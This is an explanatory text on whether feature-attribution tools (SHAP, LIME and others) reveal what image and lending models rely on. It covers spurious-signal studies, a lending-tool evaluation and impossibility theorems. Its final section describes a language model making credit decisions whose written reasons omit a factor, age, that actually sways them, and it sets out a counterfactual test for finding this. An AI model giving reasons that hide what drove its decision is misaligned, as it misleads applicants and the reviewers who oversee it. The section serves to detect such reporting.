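Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty carried the letters "MGH", so a model could recognise this class by the letters without using the bones.

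To confirm that a model used the signal, they took images it had placed in other classes, added the signal and counted how often the prediction changed to the planted class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time. Models with a rate below 10% for every signal served as normal models for comparison. This test of whether a model used the signal did not rely on any explanation method.

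They then tested four local attribution methods, which map how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They compared the maps using a similarity score. Unrelated images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. The scores below are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. One method, Guided Backprop, has its own column because its scores were higher.

| Maps compared | Three methods | Guided Backprop |
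|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also, somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it. A reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model was faulty.

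The last row covers a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. With Guided Backprop, the two models' maps look much the same. The other methods' maps differ more, but a reviewer rarely has a normal model to compare with, and the maps of two normal models may differ too. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

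*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation methods on unknown signals. It argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated a model that identifies dog breeds from 1 (definitely would not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

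| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | **2** |

The attribution maps made people more doubtful about the spurious model, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on something a person has named in advance, such as stripes.

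These experiments used images, so they don't directly show how well people would find faults in a credit model. Tabular data should make the task easier in one respect, because a chart can label a bar "age", whereas a reviewer has to recognise a feature in an image from a pattern of pixels. But the reviewer still has to realise that the model shouldn't be using age, and a fault spread over several proxies may be as hard to see as the blur in the images.

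A reviewer who reads only local explanations can also miss a signal because few cases have it. Suppose a bank's model takes $8,000 off the limit of any customer with a certain flag on their record, and 1% of customers have the flag. If the flag is unrelated to the other features, its SHAP value is −$7,920 for those customers and +$80 for everyone else. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen explanations has about a 60% chance of seeing only the +$80 value.

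Planted tests on tabular data have also had mixed results. In the simulation described earlier, Chang and colleagues' search ranked the altered feature only third.

### Testing tools on lending models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed evaluation of explanation tools for lending, which had no planted signal. FinRegLab worked with researchers at Stanford to test tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The results cover global, cohort and local explanations.

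They used American credit records from 2009 to 2017 to train four models that predict default. The two simple models, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and a small neural network, used up to 44 features. The two complex models, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model (which combines many decision trees), used more than 600. Because nobody knew which features mattered most in these models, the researchers checked whether the features each tool named did better than randomly chosen features, or than other features closely correlated with them.

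**Local level.** Each tool named four features behind the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers then ran two tests:

- In the matching test, they looked for another applicant with similar values for the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the other applicant too.
- In the perturbation test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and ran the model again. If the features matter, the predicted risk should fall.

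For the two complex models, the average results were:

| How the tool chose the four features | Matching applicants the model would accept (lower is better) | Refused applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Here, a positive SHAP value means that the feature raised the predicted risk. Two other tools ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. They did worse in the matching test, where the model would have accepted up to 24% of the matching applicants. This makes sense, because a tool that ignores the sign can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal.

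LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Changing the features it named got 16% of the refused applicants accepted, compared with 9% for positive SHAP values. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME's linear approximation suits a logistic regression.

A wrong explanation can do well on the matching test. The invented bank's model uses only the account balance, but a tool might attribute a 25-year-old's low limit to their age. That explanation would seem right, because 90% of the bank's customers under 30 have a low balance and therefore a low limit, compared with 50% of all customers. The perturbation test would expose the mistake, since changing the customer's age wouldn't change the limit.

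But a low score on the perturbation test doesn't necessarily mean that a tool chose the wrong four features. Even with the best tool, changing the four it chose got only 15% of applicants accepted by the complex models. Some applicants were probably far from the threshold, and with hundreds of features, changing any four may have little effect.

**Cohort level.** Each tool listed ten features that contributed most to the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and others. The researchers measured this gap by dividing the minority approval rate by that of other applicants, so 1 means equal rates.

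The researchers first reweighted the data so that a feature named by a tool had the same distribution in both groups. For the XGBoost model, this raised the ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Reweighting for each tool's top three features at once raised the ratio by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for random features. Tools that used both a feature's SHAP values and its connection with minority status beat the random choice 98% of the time when the researchers reweighted for one feature. Tools that didn't measure importance in the model beat it only 19% of the time.

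The results were very different when the researchers changed the ten features themselves, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. The table shows how often this narrowed the gap:

| Model | Ratio of approval rates improved | Gap in average predictions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63% | 73% |
| XGBoost | **4%** | 68% |
| Larger neural network | **14%** | 75% |

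Reweighting the groups so that they have the same distribution of bankruptcies also makes them more alike in related respects, such as past defaults, whereas changing the number of bankruptcies on each record leaves the past defaults as they were. In a complex model, the same change can also lower the predicted risk for some people and raise it for others, so no single direction is right for a whole group. The tools were therefore fairly good at finding features that mark the difference between the groups, but this doesn't mean that the model's reliance on each of those features causes the gap.

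That distinction matters to a lender who wants to reduce the gap. Two companies recommended removing the features that contributed most to it and retraining the model. In an earlier workshop paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that this made the models significantly less accurate but not significantly fairer. A likely reason is that other features carried much of the same information. Automated searches for models that were both fair and accurate worked better.

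At the global level, the researchers used each tool to select the ten features that mattered most to the model overall, then changed all ten for every applicant. For 14 of the 16 sets chosen with SHAP, this lowered the predicted risk more than changing either random or closely correlated features did. Both failures involved the XGBoost model. Permutation importance succeeded in only one of three attempts on each of the complex models, partly because the test measured changes in predictions rather than accuracy.

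SHAP tools generally did well at all three levels, but results varied, and details such as the treatment of signs made a large difference. Blattner and colleagues caution that their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a real lender would do. The data provider also hid the names of some features, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending to question odd results.

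### When methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same model in different ways, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) call "the disagreement problem". In the lending evaluation, when two tools explained the same refusal by one of the complex models, their explanations shared an average of only 0.7 of the four features, so an applicant might reasonably doubt both.

One reply is that the methods often measure different things. For example, age affects the original invented bank's limits without making them more accurate, so it has a high mean absolute SHAP value but low permutation importance. Herbinger and colleagues attribute disagreements between methods of the same general type to how they handle interactions and dependence between features.

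Tools can disagree even when they measure nearly the same thing. Two tools that both chose the largest positive SHAP values agreed on only 1.8 of the four features for the complex models. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to overlapping features. A complex model may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools can pick different ones to describe the same problem.

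Sorting features into broader families, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, raised the average agreement between SHAP tools on the complex models from 2.7 to 8.0 out of ten at the global level. At the local level, agreement between the tools that used positive SHAP values rose only from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. Some increase is inevitable, since two tools are more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer categories.

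Overlapping features cause a further problem when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are collinear, meaning that one can be largely predicted from others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked, depends on there being equally good models that use the features differently.

For example, suppose two features both record how long someone has been a customer, one in months and the other in years. One training run produces a model that relies mostly on the months, and the next produces an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the years. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put a different feature first each time, while a stable ranking has to keep the same order. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of these two features undecided,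 which makes it incomplete.

The size of the problem depends on the type of model. In the paper's analysis of boosted decision trees, the attributions of two features with a correlation of ρ differ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9, one feature's attribution would be about five times the other's. The paper also gives a version of the formula adjusted to fit experiments. For Lasso, which may drop one of the two features, the ratio is infinite.

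An incomplete ranking is usually the best choice for a bank. The bank can report one number for "length of relationship" without claiming that the months column matters more than the years column. It can still examine the two columns separately to find out which one the current model uses.

### Can attributions do better than guessing?

Another objection is that attributions may not answer the questions people use them for, even when everyone agrees on how to compute them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about small changes to one case, such as whether a slightly higher balance would raise this customer's limit. They prove that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing at such questions, given these premises:

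- **The attributions add up.** Their sum is the prediction minus the average prediction over the comparison population.
- **The method is linear.** If a model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both of these conditions.
- **The feature can vary.** It takes a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the comparison population lies outside the small range in question.
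- **The model could have almost any shape.** It belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.
- **The user has only the attribution.** They know nothing else that narrows down what the model might be, and their method has to work for every model in the class.

Suppose the user wants to distinguish models in which a higher balance raises the limit from models in which it lowers it. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer for the first kind of model, and the specificity the worst-case chance for the second. The theorem states that

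sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already adds up to 1.

For example, suppose three models set a credit limit from the balance alone. A third of customers have a balance of 0, a third have 5 and a third have 10, in thousands of dollars. The limit changes linearly between the balances in the table.

| Balance | Limit in model A | Limit in model B | Limit in model C |
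|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| **5** | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over customers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For a customer with a balance of 5, every model gives a limit of 6, which is 2 above the average, so the SHAP value of the balance is +2 in every model. But saving another $1,000 would raise the customer's limit by $1,000 in model A, lower it by $1,000 in model B and make no difference in model C. Nobody could tell from the +2 which would happen. The proof constructs models like these for any attribution and any pair of behaviours near the case.

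The theorem is about the worst case, so ordinary models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. To find how a network actually responded to a feature, they moved that feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient, or local slope, did much better on some of the tabular data, but they sometimes failed too.

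Part of this result comes from how the researchers used the attributions. In one task, if a feature's attribution was above a threshold, they predicted that increasing the feature would increase the output. For example, a model might raise the limit by 10 cents for every extra dollar of savings. The SHAP value of savings is then positive for customers with above-average savings and negative for those below average, although saving more would raise the limit for all of them. If the threshold is zero, the test gives the wrong answer for everyone below average. A user who also knew the customer's savings, the average and the fact that the model was linear could work out the right answer from the same SHAP value.

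The experiment is still relevant because people do read attributions this way. A customer who sees a negative value for savings may well conclude that they should save less. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

You can find out what happens when a feature changes by changing it and running the model again. This is the best reply to the impossibility result, and it comes from the same paper. In the example above, a single run with a balance of 6 would distinguish models A, B and C.

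Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs a reviewer needs to find out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere within a range. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, and the reviewer wants to detect a change of size ε within a range of width δ. The output needs a width of at least 2ε/L to rise by ε and fall back again. If this all happens inside the range, one random value detects it with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ), and n random values detect it with a probability of at least

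1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For instance, suppose a credit limit can change by at most $1 for each extra dollar of balance, and a reviewer wants to find any change of $500 within a $10,000 range of balances. Testing one random balance has at least a 10% chance of detecting such a change, so testing 50 has at least a 99.5% chance. If the model ignores the balance over this range, the limit never changes, so the test cannot raise a false alarm.

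Testing features takes many more model runs when they act in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking small changes to ten features together could take about 20,000 runs. A model with 600 features has 179,700 pairs and far more groups of three. Attributions can help by suggesting which features to test first.

A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so an outside reviewer should ask for access to the model itself. Blattner and colleagues mention a related approach called "discrimination stress testing", in which a regulator examines how a model treats hypothetical groups of applicants before a lender starts using it.

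Direct tests have the same weaknesses as interventional SHAP. They can create unrealistic customers, and they miss proxies, so a reviewer also has to compare different groups' average limits.

### When a language model makes the decision

A lender could also give an application to a large language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The reasons look like a local explanation, but the model writes them as it writes any other text, so they may not match what affected the decision.

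A reviewer can test for unstated reasons by changing one fact about the applicant. Suppose they submit the same invented application 100 times with an age of 25 and 100 times with an age of 50. They need many runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model approves 40 of the applications at age 25 and 70 at age 50, a difference of 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 17 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewer then reads the reasons the model gave for the 60 refusals at age 25. If it cited low savings and a short credit history but never age, it relies on age without disclosing it.

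This is hidden reliance, as in a tabular model, but with different causes. When averaging or an unsuitable comparison population hides a tabular model's reliance on age, an analyst can often reveal it by recalculating the attributions. Asking a language model for the reasons again only produces more text, so the reviewer has to go back to changing the application.

Holding everything else fixed is also harder with text. With a tabular model, the reviewer can change one input column. A written application might give the applicant's age and also mention that they left university two years ago. If the reviewer changes only the age, to 50, the model may respond to the unusual combination of details. If the reviewer also changes when the applicant left university, the test no longer isolates the stated age.

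The variation between runs makes individual cases less certain too. The model refuses 60 applications at age 25 and 30 at age 50. Age therefore accounts for about half of the refusals at 25, but the reviewer can't tell which ones. With a tabular model that always gives the same output for the same inputs, changing the age on one customer's application would show whether age caused that refusal.

Mentioning age doesn't prove that a model relies on it either. A language model might write that it considered the applicant's age, yet approve the same share of applications at every age. The reviewer therefore has to check both whether the decisions change with the feature and whether the written reasons mention it. If age counted against an applicant but the model's written reasons left it out, copying those reasons into a refusal notice wouldn't be enough for a US lender.
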